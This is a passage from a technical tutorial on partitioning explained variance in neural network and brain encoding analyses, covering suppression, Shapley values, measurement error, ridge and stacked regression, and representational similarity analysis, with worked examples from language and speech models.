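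The negative value is correct. Each factor hides the effect of the other, so the two together predict much more than their separate results suggest. The name "shared variance" is misleading, because the quantity is the sum of what the factors explain separately, minus what they explain together. Statisticians call the negative case suppression. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* distinguishes several kinds. The example here is reciprocal suppression, in which both predictors correlate positively with the outcome but negatively with each other.

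Suppression can also occur when the factors correlate positively. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* defines classical suppression as the case where a predictor has no correlation with the outcome, but adding it to the regression raises R². This happens, for example, if a unit computes class − 0.6 × word and the two factors correlate at $r = 0.6$. Word alone explains none of the unit's variance and class alone explains 64%, but together they explain all of it.

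A factor's coefficient can even change sign. According to the formula in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, the standardized coefficient of $x_2$ is

$$\beta_2 = \frac{r_{y2} - r\, r_{y1}}{1 - r^2}$$

where $r_{y1}$ and $r_{y2}$ are the correlations of the two factors with $y$. It is negative whenever $r_{y2}$ is smaller than $r\,r_{y1}$, even if $r_{y2}$ is positive. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (2026), a study of language models, uses suppression to explain one such disagreement. The estimated effect of frequency was probably negative when modeled alone, but leaned positive, without clear evidence either way, once predictability was in the regression too.

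Some researchers set negative variances to zero. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) does this to negative values of R² because "negative variance lacks interpretability". This is defensible for a single model, since a negative R² on new data means only that the model predicts worse than the mean. Setting a negative shared part to zero would be a mistake, because the remaining parts in the example would then add up to 160%. *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability* instead reports negative shared parts for every overlap that involves gender and interprets them as suppression.

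*Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) warns that suppression can inflate the variance explained by a joint model, and therefore the unique variance. The joint model in the example predicts perfectly, so its explained variance is not inflated. But the paper is right that a factor's unique variance can exceed the variance it explains alone (80% versus 20% in the example), so unique variance is not a portion of the factor's own R².

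For a whole layer, let $a$ and $b$ be the effect vectors of two standardized factors, so that the representation is $x_1 a + x_2 b$ plus a constant. Its total variance is $T = \lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2r\, a \cdot b$, and the parts are:

$$\text{unique}_1 = \frac{(1-r^2)\lVert a \rVert^2}{T} \qquad \text{unique}_2 = \frac{(1-r^2)\lVert b \rVert^2}{T} \qquad \text{shared} = \frac{r^2\left(\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert b \rVert^2\right) + 2r\, a \cdot b}{T}$$

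The shared part depends on the inputs through $r$ and on the network through $a \cdot b$. If the effects are at right angles, as word and part of speech nearly were in the language models that Houghton and colleagues tested, $a \cdot b$ is zero and the shared part can't be negative. For two such effects of equal length, the shared part is 36% when $r$ is either $0.6$ or $-0.6$. If the effects pointed in the same direction, it would be 60% at $r = 0.6$.

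### Word vectors in an image generator

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, partitioned the variance of word vectors using partly correlated factors. They trained small image generators on captions like "red square above and to the left of blue circle", which T5, a pretrained language model, turns into one vector per token. They wanted to know what the vector for the second shape word, here *circle*, contains besides the word itself.

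Their method extends the one-hot regressions to any number of factors by means of projection matrices. Let $X$ be the table of vectors after subtracting the mean of each column, and let $Z_f$ hold the one-hot columns for factor $f$, also centered. The projection matrix is

$$P_f = Z_f \left(Z_f^\top Z_f\right)^{+} Z_f^\top$$

where $+$ marks the pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse but tolerates redundant columns. Multiplying $X$ by $P_f$ replaces each row with the mean of its level. We can build $P_{\text{all}}$ in the same way from the columns of all factors, and $P_{-f}$ from the columns of all factors except $f$. Then

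$$R^2_{\text{marginal}} = \frac{\lVert P_f X \rVert^2}{\lVert X \rVert^2} \qquad R^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{\lVert P_{\text{all}} X \rVert^2 - \lVert P_{-f} X \rVert^2}{\lVert X \rVert^2}$$

The marginal R² is the share of variance a factor explains when it is the only one in the model, and the partial R² is its unique variance, the share it explains beyond the other factors. In a balanced design $P_{\text{all}} = P_f + P_{-f}$, so the two are equal.

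The three factors together explained 74.9% of the variance:

| Factor | Levels | Marginal R² | Partial R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color and shape of the second object | 6 | 57.8% | 43.9% |
| Shape of the first object | 3 | 18.9% | 5.0% |
| Spatial relation | 8 | 12.1% | 12.1% |

The prompts combined every spatial relation with every pair of objects, so the relation's marginal and partial values agree. But the two objects always had different shapes, so if the second is a circle, the first must be a square or a triangle. Each object factor is therefore 13.9 points lower in the partial column than in the marginal column, and this difference is the variance the two factors share.

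Suppose the vector depended only on the second shape and all ordered pairs of different shapes were equally common. When the first shape is a circle, the second is a square or a triangle, so the average vector is displaced by minus half the effect of *circle* as the second shape. Because variance depends on the square of the displacement, the first shape would appear to explain a quarter as much variance as the second, despite having no effect. This is enough to account for most of the gap between 18.9% and 5.0%.

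The ranking depends on the column. The first shape matters more than the spatial relation by marginal R², but less than half as much by partial R². Readers also have to check what "partial" means, because some authors use it for a factor's share of the variance that the other factors leave unexplained. Wang and colleagues report that quantity separately as partial eta-squared, and for the spatial relation it is 32%, compared with a partial R² of 12%.

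When they treated the second object's color and shape as separate additive factors, the total fell from 74.9% to 73.2%. The missing 1.7 points are the interaction between the two. They also compared the T5 vector with the output of a small learned network that feeds it into the image generator:

| | Second shape | Second color | First shape | Relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, marginal | 51.4% | 4.7% | 18.9% | 12.1% | |
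| T5, partial | 37.5% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 12.1% | 73.2% |
| After the small network, marginal | 16.9% | 8.0% | 9.0% | 21.3% | |
| After the small network, partial | 14.9% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 21.3% | 53.4% |

The image generator may plausibly amplify the spatial relation, as Wang and colleagues suggest. But a share can also rise because other variation shrinks, and the differences between shapes clearly shrank relative to the total. The overlap between the two shapes also fell, from 13.9 points to about 2. The captions were the same in both cases, so this change must come from the size and direction of the effects.

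The generator does use the relation information in this vector. Wang and colleagues subtracted the effect vector of one relation, such as "lower left", and added three times the vector of another. The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colors. Hiding the relation words themselves from the generator had little effect on its images.

### Order and averaging

An older way to divide variance is to enter the factors one at a time and credit each with the increase in R². Before they are divided by the total sum of squares, these increases are called sequential sums of squares. The increases always add up to the full model's R², but each factor's share depends on the order. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the first shape gets 18.9% and the second object 43.9% if the first shape is entered first. In the opposite order, the second object gets 57.8% and the first shape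 5.0%. A factor's marginal R² is the credit it gets when entered first, and its partial R² is the credit it gets when entered last. A fixed order makes sense if the question implies one. For example, to test whether context explains anything beyond the current word, we would enter the current word first.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, remove the dependence on order by averaging over all orders. With two factors, each gets its unique variance plus half of the shared variance. In the captions, the first shape and the spatial relation would get nearly equal credit, at 11.9% and 12.1%. Each of the three methods therefore leads to a different conclusion about the same two factors.

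The product measure also divides the full joint R² among the factors. For standardized variables, it multiplies each factor's coefficient by the factor's correlation with the activation. With two factors, each gets half of the covariance term, $2r\,a \cdot b$, instead of half of the shared variance. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the measure in *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* to divide the prediction of brain activity among visual features, scene descriptions and social ratings.

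These splits are convenient because they produce one number per factor, but they discard information. Here are four cases with a single unit:

| What the unit computes | $r$ | Class alone | Word alone | Unique to class | Unique to word | Shared | Shapley (class, word) | Product (class, word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class + word | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
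| Class + word | −0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Class only | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.82, 0.18 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| Class − 0.6 × word | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.82, 0.18 | 1.00, 0.00 |

In the third row, the unit doesn't use the word, yet word gets a Shapley value of 0.18 because it correlates with class. In the fourth row, the unit does use the word, and word again gets 0.18. The product measure gives word nothing in both rows, which is correct only in the third. Neither split can distinguish a factor that the unit uses from one that it doesn't. The unique variance can, at least when the labels are accurate, since it is 0 in the third row and 0.36 in the fourth. Reporting the R² of all three regressions takes little effort and lets a reader calculate any of the splits.

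Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, reported both unique variance and Shapley values for the same data. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features out of thousands, on layer 24 of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 sorted the features into five groups, and people checked a sample. Guo and colleagues then used the features to predict fMRI recordings of eight people listening to stories. Here the network's features are the predictors and the brain supplies the outcome, but the arithmetic is the same:

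| Feature group | R² alone | Unique variance | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| Syntactic | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Prediction | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Lexical | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Other | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The full model had an R² of 0.092. Semantic features uniquely account for 52% of that, and 28% is shared. Using Shapley values, Guo and colleagues put the semantic share at 65%. Shapley values should add up to the full R², but these add up to 0.083, and the 65% is a share of that smaller total. As a share of 0.092, the semantic Shapley value is 59%, so about half of the apparent rise from 52% to 65% comes from the change of denominator.

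The unique value is itself uncertain. Guo and colleagues also trained a model on the non-semantic features alone, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.189 with the recordings. Squaring this gives an R² of 0.036, which would leave 0.056, or 61%, unique to the semantic features. This estimate may be off because the square of an average correlation need not equal the average of the squared correlations, although the R² values for the separate groups in the table do match the squares of the reported correlations. The semantic features come first on every measure, so their rank is more reliable than the exact percentage.

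Guo and colleagues also argue that Shapley values don't depend on how many features a group has. The method does treat each group as a single player, but a larger group can still fit more, and 41% of the features were semantic. Their comparison with random features is better evidence. Random sets with the same total activation variance reached a correlation of 0.213, compared with 0.285 for the semantic set.

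### Labels with errors

So far, every label has been correct. Suppose again that a unit depends only on class and that word and class have a correlation of 0.6, but now an automatic tagger assigns the class labels and gets about 15% of them wrong at random. The labels then have a reliability of about 0.5, meaning that about half of their variance reflects the true class.

The class labels alone now explain 50% of the variance, and word alone still explains 36%. Together they explain 61%. Word therefore has a unique variance of 11%, although word has no direct effect on the unit, and the unique variance of class has fallen from 64% to 25%. This happens because word is now a second clue to the true class. If the tagger labels *walk* a noun, we have reason to doubt the label because *walk* is usually a verb.

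*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the same problem with ice cream. On hot days, people buy more ice cream and more people drown in swimming pools, so the two correlate. In a simulation of 120 days, the correlation was 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Westfall and Yarkoni then replaced the temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4. Controlling for these ratings reduced the correlation only to 0.33, which was still statistically significant. In 92% of 10,000 simulations, ice cream sales appeared to predict drownings even after controlling for the heat ratings.

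More data makes this worse, because the bias stays the same size while the random error shrinks, so a test becomes more likely to detect the bias. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% would find an effect that doesn't exist. With 3,000 observations, correlations of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.4, the rate was 48%. With 30,000 observations and correlations of only 0.2, it was 76%, and raising the reliability to 0.8 only reduced it to 25%. Researchers who study networks can easily record hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a tiny p-value is weak evidence of a unique contribution if the control variable is noisy.

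If we know the reliability, we can correct for it. In the tagger example, the class labels correlate 0.71 with the activation and 0.42 with word. Dividing both by 0.71, the square root of the reliability, gives the true values of 1 and 0.6, and the unique variance of word disappears. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build measurement error into the regression. When the reliability is unknown, researchers can try a range of values to find how low it would have to be to explain away the effect.

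### Regressing one factor out first

Some researchers remove the unwanted factor from the one they care about instead of comparing R² values. This residual method predicts $x_1$ from $x_2$, subtracts the prediction and uses what remains of $x_1$ to predict the activation. For the ten inputs at the start, the remainder is word − 0.6 × class, and it explains 20% of the variance, which equals the unique variance of word. The two methods always agree when the fits use ordinary least squares and R² is calculated on the same data as the fit.

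Variance partitioning and the residual method can disagree on new data. Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues (2025) compared them on simulated data with known unique variance in *Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings*. Variance partitioning slightly overestimated the unique variance, and the residual method tended to underestimate it. The underestimate was larger when they removed the shared information with ridge regression than with ordinary least squares, because ridge regression penalizes large coefficients and can leave some of that information behind.

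They then compared the methods on fMRI recordings of people reading stories. Word meanings predicted activity in the visual cortex, presumably because words with different meanings also look different on the screen. Controlling for the letters on the screen, with 26 features, removed most of this predictive power under every method. Controlling for visual motion, with 4,028 features, worked well only with variance partitioning. The residual method left much of the predictive power, especially in its ridge version.

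Schultheiß and colleagues conclude that the residual method requires checking that one set of features linearly predicts the other. If it doesn't, the subtraction removes little and the "unique" remainder still contains the confound. The right answer for the brain data is unknown, so their comparison on that data assumes that meaning has little effect of its own in visual cortex. But the need for the linear check follows from how the residual method works, and variance partitioning avoids the extra regression.

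### Changing the inputs

Shapley values, product measures and sequential sums of squares all divide the same explained variance in different ways, and none of them removes the shared part. More inputs from the same source wouldn't remove it either. With ten million inputs in the proportions 4, 1, 1, 4, the shared variance would still be 0.6. A balanced design would remove it, so word and class would each explain 50%, and the marginal, partial and Shapley shares would all agree.

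The correlation between factors depends on the inputs, so researchers can change it by choosing different inputs. Huang and colleagues found that low-level visual features and scene descriptions were strongly related in the movie *Despicable Me* but almost unrelated in *Partly Cloudy*. Ratings of how pleasant a scene was and how much it revealed about the characters' minds correlated positively in one movie and negatively in two others.

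Breaking a correlation can reveal a difference that partitioning missed. Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021), in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, predicted how people would judge strangers' faces, for example as trustworthy, from the features of two networks, one trained to recognize individual faces and the other to recognize objects. Variance partitioning showed that the two networks explained almost the same variance. Keles and colleagues then altered the color, hair and brightness of the pictures, which they expected to change people's judgments very little. The correlation between predictions and judgments fell by 0.28 on average for the object network and by only 0.05 for the face network. The object network's features had depended partly on properties of the photographs that happened to correlate with the judgments.

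If every combination of factor values occurs in the data, a researcher can also rebalance the data by weighting each cell mean equally. For the ten inputs, this gives word and class 50% each. Rare cells then count as much as common ones, so noise in their means affects the result more, and the result describes a balanced set of inputs instead of ordinary text. If a combination is missing, the researcher has to create inputs that contain it. T5 accepts any caption, so adding captions with two circles or two squares would be enough to separate the first shape from the second in Wang and colleagues' analysis of T5's vectors.

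For some factors, no such inputs exist. Shen and colleagues propose applying their removal test to grammatical category, in a regression that also includes word identity. But *the* is never a verb, and when a word has only one category, its one-hot label already determines that category. Removing the category labels then can't raise the error on the fitted data, whether or not the model encodes category.

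## How do encoding models predict activations from features?

Part of speech has levels, so we can average the activations at each one. Loudness and pitch don't, and researchers usually describe a word's meaning with a vector of a hundred or more numbers. An encoding model can take all of these into one regression:

1. Compute the features of every input and group them into sets, such as acoustic or syntactic features. Place the sets side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, with one row per input.
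2. Using some of the inputs, fit a regression from $X$ to the activation of each unit.
3. Predict the activations for the held-out inputs and compute R² there.
4. Remove one feature set, refit and test again. The drop in R² is that set's unique variance.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) warn that fitting a model once and looking for large weights, though quicker, can mislead when features are correlated or the fit includes a penalty. Usually both are true. If two features are correlated, weight can shift from one to the other while the predictions barely change.

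Similar inputs should stay on the same side of the split. Consecutive fMRI samples are correlated, so in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) keep each recording run together when they choose the penalty. For a language model, the equivalent would be to hold out whole documents.

### One penalty or several

Ordinary least squares is unstable when features are strongly correlated, and it has no unique solution when there are more features than inputs. Ridge regression solves both problems by adding a penalty on large weights:

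$$\hat b = \arg\min_b \; \lVert y - Xb \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert b \rVert^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here $y$ contains one unit's activations, $b$ contains the weights, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They try several values and keep the one that predicts best on parts of the training data left out of the fit. The matrix that multiplies $y$ is the same for every unit, so for a given $\lambda$ they need to compute it only once for the whole layer.

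The penalty is equivalent to assuming that all weights come from the same normal distribution around zero. If the features are standardized and uncorrelated, this implies that a set of 1,000 features explains 50 times as much variance as a set of 20, which is often badly wrong.

Suppose 20 features account for 20% of a unit's variance, 1,000 other features account for another 20%, and 60% is unrelated to either set. We have 3,000 training inputs, and all features are standardized and uncorrelated. On average, a set of $p$ features with a true share $S$ then adds this much to the held-out R²:

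$$S - (1-c)^2 S - c^2\,\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad c = \frac{n}{n+\lambda}$$

The factor $c$ is how much the penalty shrinks each weight, $n$ is the number of training inputs and $\sigma^2$ is the unrelated variance, here 0.6. The first subtraction is the signal lost to shrinkage, and the second is the cost of fitting noise. These are the results for several penalties:

| Penalty | Added by the 20 features | Added by the 1,000 features | Total |
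|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for both | 19.6% | 0.8% | 20.4% |
| 3,000 for both | 14.9% | 10.0% | 24.9% |
| 1,530 for both (best single value) | 17.5% | 9.0% | 26.5% |
| 60 for the small set, 3,000 for the large | 19.6% | 10.0% | 29.6% |

A penalty that suits the small set lets the large set overfit until it is nearly useless. A penalty that suits the large set costs the small one about a quarter of its share. Banded ridge regression avoids the compromise by giving each feature set $X_i$ its own penalty:

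$$\hat b = \arg\min_b \; \Big\lVert y - \sum_i X_i b_i \Big\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i \lVert b_i \rVert^2$$

Dupré la Tour and colleagues show that giving each feature set its own penalty is the same as rescaling each set and then using ordinary ridge regression. Doubling a set's scale has the same effect as dividing its penalty by four, so with a single penalty, a set's share of the explained variance can depend on its units of measurement.

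### Voxelwise models

*The Hierarchical Cortical Organization of Human Speech Processing* (de Heer, Huth and colleagues, 2017) had a similar imbalance. Seven people listened to about two hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. De Heer and colleagues predicted each voxel's activity from 80 spectral features (the power at different sound frequencies), 22 articulatory features (how the mouth forms each speech sound) and 985 semantic features (how often a word occurs near each of 985 common words). They fitted a model to each of the seven combinations of the three sets and tested the models on a separate story. The unique contribution of spectral features was mostly in early auditory cortex, while that of semantic features extended across much of the cortex beyond it.

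De Heer and colleagues recognized that a penalty large enough for the semantic features could suppress the articulatory ones, and derived a method that preserves each set's own shrinkage. This method gave similar results but somewhat larger errors in the partition, so they reported the results from using a single penalty.

Nunez-Elizalde, Huth and Gallant (2019) argued for banded ridge regression in *Voxelwise encoding models with non-spherical multivariate normal priors*. Their short paper *Improving predictive models using non-spherical Gaussian priors* gives an example that combines movement features and object labels to predict the brain activity of three people watching movies. Using a separate penalty for each feature set gave far better predictions than using one penalty for both, which predicted poorly.

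Cross-validation can also choose a penalty so high that it effectively removes a feature set from the model. Dupré la Tour and colleagues fitted 22 feature sets to 85,483 voxels from a person watching short films. In most of the well-predicted voxels, ordinary ridge regression used the equivalent of 2.4 to 10.3 sets, compared with 1.0 to 3.7 for banded ridge regression. Removing a set helps when it predicts a voxel only because it is correlated with a better set. But if two sets are nearly identical, which one the model keeps can depend on details of the optimizer. A set with no weight in a banded model may therefore still predict the activations well on its own.

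### Negative unique variance

Adding features to a least-squares regression can lower R² on held-out data, though never on the data used for the fit. De Heer and colleagues found that a joint model sometimes predicted worse than a model using only some of its features, which produced negative values in the variance partition. This happened most often when they combined the large semantic feature set with a small set that added little.

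The invented unit shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the 1,000 features are irrelevant, so that 80% of the variance is unrelated to either set. The 20 useful features alone reach an R² of 19.5%. With the best single penalty, the joint model reaches 8.5%, so the unique variance of the large set is −11%. Banded ridge regression could bring the unique variance close to zero by giving the irrelevant features a very large penalty.

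A single penalty can also create shared variance between uncorrelated feature sets. In the original example, where the two sets are uncorrelated and both matter, the small set alone explains 19.6% of the variance, the large set alone 10.0% and the joint model 26.5%, so the shared part is 3.1%.

Even with ideal penalties, the large set gets only half of its true 20%, because 3,000 inputs are too few to estimate 1,000 small weights well. A held-out unique share therefore measures how much a feature set improves predictions of activations on new inputs, given this much training data. Differences between a small set's share and a large one's partly reflect how easy each set is to fit.

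De Heer and colleagues corrected the negative values by replacing their estimates with the nearest set in which no part was negative. This reduced the error in their simulations, but it would also erase real suppression, which makes shared variance negative even with unlimited data. Setting negative R² values to zero also biases averages over many units upward. It removes the errors below zero and keeps those above, so units that a feature set can't predict at all will have a positive average R².

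### Stacked regression

Lin, Naselaris and colleagues (2024), in *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*, avoid fitting all features at once. They fit a separate ridge regression $f_j$ for each feature set $x_j$ and then combine the predictions:

$$\hat y = \sum_j \alpha_j f_j(x_j), \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ minimize the squared error on training data left out when fitting each $f_j$. A feature set that predicts poorly can get a weight of zero, so adding it should do little harm.

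Lin and colleagues tested stacking on fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. The feature sets were seven layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, each compressed to 1,024 dimensions. In each of the 2,000 best-predicted voxels of one person, the stacked model predicted better than the best single layer. A ridge regression on all seven layers together often did worse than the best single layer.

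Requiring the weights to add up to 1 is a problem if a unit sums separate contributions. Suppose $y = x_1 + x_2$, where the two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The separate regressions correctly predict $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the best stacked prediction is their average, which has an R² of 75% instead of 100%. Each feature's unique variance comes out as 25% instead of 50%. Lin and colleagues suggest including the regression on all features as another candidate in the stack, which would fix this example. Without it, stacking is a poor choice for testing whether a representation is a sum of parts.

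### The Encoding Probe

Shen and colleagues applied the remove-and-refit procedure to speech and text models in May 2026 and called it the Encoding Probe. They used three versions of wav2vec2: the base model, which learned from 960 hours of audiobooks without labels, one fine-tuned for speech recognition and one fine-tuned to identify speakers. The text model was BERT. These were the feature sets:

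| Set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound, such as loudness and pitch |
| Phonetics | The probability of each speech sound at that moment |
| Speaker | A one-hot label |
| Syntax | Part of speech, grammatical role, depth in the syntax tree, depth of the whole tree, position in the sentence and sentence length |
| Lexicon | A 100-number fastText vector, which is the same for a word in every context |

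Shen and colleagues sampled about 230,000 frames of speech, each a small fraction of a second long, and about 180,000 pieces of words for the text model. They fit a ridge regression on four fifths of the data, with one penalty for all feature sets, and tested it on the rest. With only a few hundred features, overfitting should matter much less here than in brain recordings. They also checked whether removing a feature set raised the error just because the regression had fewer columns. Shuffling the set's rows instead, which keeps the columns but destroys their relation to the activations, gave nearly the same results.

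Their first case study compares speaker identity with the sound itself:

| Version of wav2vec2 | Decoding probe | Encoding Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Speaker accuracy is highest in the last layer; phone accuracy falls in the last two | Acoustics and phonetics both contribute more than speaker |
| Speech recognition | Speaker accuracy falls in later layers but stays above baseline; phone accuracy stays high | Speaker contributes very little; in upper layers, phonetics contributes more than in the base model and acoustics less |
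| Speaker identification | Speaker accuracy rises in later layers; phone accuracy falls but stays above baseline | From about layer 7, acoustics and phonetics contribute almost nothing beyond speaker |

The base model's speaker accuracy of 94.5% comes from its last layer, where phone accuracy is only 46.3%. Even there, removing the acoustic features raises the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker labels does. Overlap between the two feature sets is unlikely to explain this, because a linear classifier given only the acoustic features identifies the speaker 6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for always guessing the most common speaker.

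The speaker-identification model gives the most extreme result. In layers 9 to 12, the full regression explains nearly all the variance, but without the speaker labels it explains almost none. This resembles the neural collapse of image classifiers. However, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned this model on the same 100-hour collection of recordings from which they drew the test frames. They held these frames out of the regression, but the model had probably been trained on them. A public speaker-identification model, fine-tuned on a different collection, gave results similar to the base model's. Speaker identity may therefore dominate this strongly only for speakers the model was trained on.

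The second case study tests whether models represent syntax beyond what the words themselves predict. Decoding probes recovered both syntactic and lexical features much better from BERT than from wav2vec2, but couldn't separate the two kinds of features. In the encoding regressions for BERT, base wav2vec2 and wav2vec2 fine-tuned for speech recognition, removing either kind raised the error, and removing the lexical features raised it more. Both effects were largest in BERT, and fine-tuning increased both in wav2vec2.

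Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode syntax beyond lexical information. This is plausible, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, the fastText vector is an imperfect control for word identity, since a linear classifier can recover the part of speech from it only 63% of the time. Part-of-speech labels may therefore improve the predictions only by helping to distinguish words. Second, the syntax set includes the word's position in the sentence, and BERT adds a position vector to every token at the input, so some of the apparent syntax in BERT may be position. Moving position into its own set and replacing fastText with one-hot word labels would test both explanations, at least for words that occur in more than one category.

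### Explaining why a model predicts the brain

Encoding models can also help explain why a network's activations predict brain activity. In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) analyzed recordings from electrodes in the brains of nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They used banded ridge regression to predict the activity at 1,268 electrodes from interpretable features, from a layer of a speech model, and from both together. The six families of interpretable features were two descriptions of the sound, the presence of speech, phonemes, syntax and meaning. For meaning, GPT-4 answered 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, such as whether it involves a physical action.

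Shimizu and colleagues divided the variance that the features and a layer both explain by the layer's own R² to find what fraction of the layer's predictive power the features can account for. This fraction was above 95% in the earliest layers of all three speech models (Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM) and still above 75% in the latest layers. So most of what these models predict about the brain can also be predicted from familiar properties of speech.

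The kind of information in HuBERT's layers changes with depth. The input layer captured 90% of the brain activity that a spectrogram (the sound's power at each frequency over time) could predict, but this share fell to 61% deeper in the network. The share for phonemes rose to about 95% in the middle and later layers. The layers only partly captured meaning. In a part of Broca's area, a language region, the best layers accounted for 37% to 44% of the variance that only the meaning features had predicted. After Shimizu and colleagues controlled for how predictable each word was, this fell to between 28% and 40%.

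These percentages describe only the part of a layer that predicts the brain, which may be a small part of its total variance. The fraction could be 95% even if most of the layer's variance had no counterpart in the recordings. The values also depend on how researchers summarize the layer. Shimizu and colleagues used the last of the 12 frames in each quarter-second. Averaging the frames instead improved the predictions slightly and lowered the fraction for Whisper's last layer from 79% to 73%. With only 7,200 time points and over 1,000 units per layer, some of the layer's own contribution may be too hard to estimate, which would make the interpretable features look more complete than they are.

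### What unexplained variance can mean

Brain recordings contain noise that no model could predict. Researchers estimate the amount of noise by repeating a stimulus and measuring how consistent the response is. Network activations have no such noise, so in principle some function of the input can explain 100% of the variance. If an encoding model explains less, it lacks features, has the wrong functional form or had too little training data.

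Adding training inputs can show whether a lack of data is limiting the held-out share. In the invented example, going from 3,000 to 30,000 training inputs would raise the large set's held-out share from 10.0% to 18.2%. If the share has stopped rising as inputs are added, more data of the same kind won't help.

To test whether the relationship between features and activations is linear, we can fit a more flexible model to the same features. In *Mind the Gap*, Han, Cho and colleagues (2025) predicted fMRI activity from the activations of Llama and Whisper. When they first compressed the brain data to 512 components, replacing linear regression with a small neural network raised the average squared correlation from 3.87% to 4.29%. When they predicted all 80,000 to 90,000 voxels directly, the neural network did worse than linear regression (3.83% compared with 4.10%), which they attribute to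 overfitting. A flexible model's failure to improve on a linear one is therefore weak evidence that the relationship is linear, unless there is enough data to fit the flexible model.

Missing features are easiest to detect when different inputs have exactly the same feature values. No function of those features can predict a difference in activation between such inputs. The activation variance within groups of such inputs is therefore a lower limit on the variance the features leave unexplained, and only adding features can reduce it.

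## What does representational similarity analysis add?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works with the distances between inputs instead of the activations of individual units. In the first invented layer, *walk* had activations (7, 3) as a noun and (7, 1) as a verb, and *play* had (1, 3) and (1, 1). The squared Euclidean distance between *walk* as a noun and *play* as a verb is 6² + 2² = 40. Doing this for every pair gives the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM):

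| | *walk*, noun | *walk*, verb | *play*, noun | *play*, verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *walk*, noun | 0 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| *walk*, verb | 4 | 0 | 40 | 36 |
| *play*, noun | 36 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| *play*, verb | 40 | 36 | 4 | 0 |

The 16 entries average 20, twice the layer's total variance of 10. The same ratio holds for any layer, so an RDM of squared distances determines the total variance that analysis of variance divides up.

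### One model RDM per factor

To test a factor, we build the RDM that we would expect if the layer represented nothing else. For word, that is 0 for two inputs with the same word and 1 for two with different words. (For a feature with many dimensions, we would use the distances between feature vectors.) Since an RDM is symmetric, only six pairs matter here:

| Pairs | Measured distance | Word model | Class model |
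|---|---|---|---|
| Same word, different class (2 pairs) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Different word, same class (2 pairs) | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Both different (2 pairs) | 40 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest analysis correlates the measured distances with each model RDM, which gives 0.99 for word and −0.41 for class. The negative value is misleading, because the layer does represent class. It arises because the two model RDMs have a correlation of −0.5, even though the design is balanced. Each pair consists of two different inputs, so two inputs with the same word must differ in class. With one input per combination of levels and $n$ inputs in total, the correlation between the model RDMs is $-1/\sqrt{n}$, so it matters much less with 100 inputs than with 4.

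Multiple regression solves this problem. The measured distances are exactly 36 × word + 4 × class, and the coefficients have the same 9-to-1 ratio as the factors' shares of variance, 90% and 10%.

Measured by R², however, word alone explains 99% of the variance in the distances in that regression, class alone 17% and both together 100%. Variance partitioning therefore attributes 83% uniquely to word, 1% uniquely to class and 16% to both. Word has 81 times the unique variance of class because R² depends on the squares of the coefficients and the distances are already squares. Partitioning an RDM exaggerates the lead of the strongest factor, so features that a network learns easily and represents strongly can dominate the comparison.

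### When factor RDMs add

The distances in the example add up because word affects only unit 1 and class affects only unit 2. More generally, suppose a representation is a word part plus a class part, $h = u(a) + v(b)$. Write $\Delta u$ for the difference between the word parts of two inputs and $\Delta v$ for the difference between their class parts. Then

$$\lVert h - h' \rVert^2 = \lVert \Delta u + \Delta v \rVert^2 = \lVert \Delta u \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta v \rVert^2 + 2\,\Delta u \cdot \Delta v$$

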